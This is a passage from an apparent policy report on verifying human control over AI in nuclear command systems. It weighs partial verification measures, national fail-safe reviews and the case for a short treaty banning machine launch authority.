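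Part of the rule concerns what people do, which examining code cannot settle. A log might record when an officer confirmed an assessment, but it could not show whether the officer had weighed the sensor data or simply clicked.

States could make some of this easier to check by building the human step into hardware. A launch panel might require a key turned by hand, with no wiring that would let a computer do the same job, and inspectors could examine a spare panel away from any base. But launch crews obey valid orders, so a key in the silo would show that people carried out the order, but not whether a president or a computer program issued it. Checking that would require a manual step in the war room, where states would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

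### Partial substitutes

Because inspection is unpromising, most practical proposals would provide less than proof of compliance. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some of these safeguards would require states to reveal very little.

Agreeing on definitions is the easiest first step. Officials could work through hypothetical cases, such as the four-minute decision, and record which ones they would all regard as a loss of human control. This would answer India's complaint and expose disagreements before an accident happens. Mennesson and Harjani add that negotiators would need to settle what counts as oversight and how anyone could hold a state accountable when its systems are secret.

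The General Assembly asked for published doctrine, which gives a state's own officers and legislators a standard to hold the state to. Other governments cannot tell whether the state follows its doctrine, but they can see when the doctrine changes. The Trump administration withdrew the 2024 framework in June 2026, showing how easily a government can drop a published rule. Because the rule was public, its withdrawal also gave other countries a reason to ask what had replaced it.

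States could also exchange test standards. Each might tell the others how many harmless events a warning system must handle without a false alarm before officers may use it, and whether testers feed it faulty sensor data. A government could do this without revealing its code or test results. It would have to keep secret the settings that determine which objects the system ignores, since an attacker could use them.

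A demonstration of procedure would reveal a little more. Officers could work through a simulated false alarm in a mock control room while foreign visitors watched them compare the AI's assessment with separate sensor data. The visitors would learn that the procedure exists and how long it takes, but not whether a tired crew would follow it. The hosts would also choose a case they knew would go well. Even so, a state without such a procedure would have to write one before holding the demonstration.

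### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews of its own systems. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A state can begin a review on its own, and its reviewers can see material that no foreign inspector could, including the code, the network and the records of past alarms.

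AI makes such reviews more necessary and more difficult. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, past safety reviews may have assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Any of these assumptions may now be wrong. Developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand the models. Commercial firms also drive AI development, largely outside government control.

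A useful review would therefore start by listing every place where AI affects what leaders see, including intelligence tools that no one has labelled as nuclear. Reviewers could then disconnect each tool to see whether crews can still do their jobs. They could feed the same false data to two supposedly independent systems to see whether both accept it. They could also trace one AI assessment through later reports to check whether an officer might mistake repeats of it for independent confirmation.

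In 1979, Brown mistakenly assured Carter that test data could not be taken for real data again. The reviewers should be independent because people who run a system have an incentive to believe they have fixed it. An independent team can still be wrong, and a government can ignore its findings.

Other states would have to take a review largely on trust, as they would a published doctrine, but they would still benefit from it. If the United States found and fixed a fault that could turn a false alarm into a launch, Russia would be safer even if its officials never heard about the repair. A government could announce that it had carried out a review, describe its scope and encourage other states to conduct their own, without publishing the weaknesses it found.

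### Whether an uncheckable ban is worth having

Sceptics can argue that a ban without inspection changes nothing, because governments that already intend to keep people in control would do so anyway and others can sign and cheat. A treaty could restrain the United States, Britain and France but leave Russia and China free. Legislators, auditors and journalists might expose a violation in the first three countries, whereas Russian and Chinese officials face much less scrutiny. The treaty might also give false comfort, particularly if "human control" meant no more than an officer pressing a button.

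States without nuclear weapons also worry about verification. According to ORF, they argue that mutual fear is worse because it is hard to check how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems, so new confidence-building measures should address AI directly.

How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. A state that secretly keeps 500 extra warheads can use them against a rival that kept its word. Secretly letting a machine order a launch, however, gives a state a system that may fire by mistake and that it cannot use as a threat. The rival is in more danger, but it would not be any safer if it built such a system itself.

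Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attacker. Suppose a state with submarines at sea already has a 95% chance of retaliating. Automation that raised this to 100% would add almost nothing to deterrence and would create a new way to start a war by accident. Such a state benefits from not automating, whether or not others keep the rule. A state that doubted it could retaliate at all would have more reason to cheat, but it could instead make its forces and command posts harder to destroy.

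The argument from self-interest weakens as the bans get broader. If AI gave a president two more minutes, or found mobile missiles that human analysts had missed, a state that gave it up would be at a disadvantage against one that had not. A rule against relying on AI alone for warning avoids most of this problem, because the state keeps the software and adds a check. A ban on all AI advice would leave the state at that disadvantage and would be nearly impossible to enforce, even at home.

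Even if restraint benefits a country without a treaty, a treaty could make that restraint last longer than one administration. A president can quickly withdraw an order, as happened with the American framework, but leaving a treaty requires formal notice and a public explanation. A treaty would also give an officer or a contractor grounds to refuse work on a forbidden system. These benefits are modest, but they do not depend on detecting violations by other countries. They make a better case for a short treaty banning machine launch authority than for a long one covering every use of AI, which might take years to negotiate and leave its most important terms vague.

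### An easier subject than other arms control

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear subjects. It doubts that they can adapt Cold War arms control to three large nuclear powers, or settle the disputes that might lead those powers to war. But concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation outside the usual arms control talks.

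The suggestion is plausible because a rule that people must order any launch would be the same for China, Russia and the United States, however many warheads they own. They would not have to destroy anything or agree on a fair ratio. Warhead limits, by contrast, require negotiators to agree on how many each country may have, and China has little interest in a limit that leaves it far behind the other two.

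Perry World House considers three obstacles to an agreement real but often overstated: AI changes fast, states want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and private companies complicate any agreement. It argues that the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough that capabilities covered by an agreement today would still be changing for years. The companies' involvement may even help, because their standards and testing practices are already partly public, so diplomats could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

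The point about test standards is the more convincing of the two. Armed forces may not stay slow to adopt AI: Strategic Command already calls it integral to its mission, and Trump's June memorandum was meant to speed up adoption. The vote on resolution 80/23 also showed that a common interest does not guarantee agreement on a text. Perry World House observes that governments have fairly easily disavowed a machine that decides on its own to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

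The centre has started a project to find measures that could work in the near and longer term, with particular attention to what China might accept. The project can build on China's record. China agreed to the 2024 statement with Biden while it was refusing nuclear arms control talks, and it abstained on the UN resolution when the other four nuclear-armed members of the NPT voted against.
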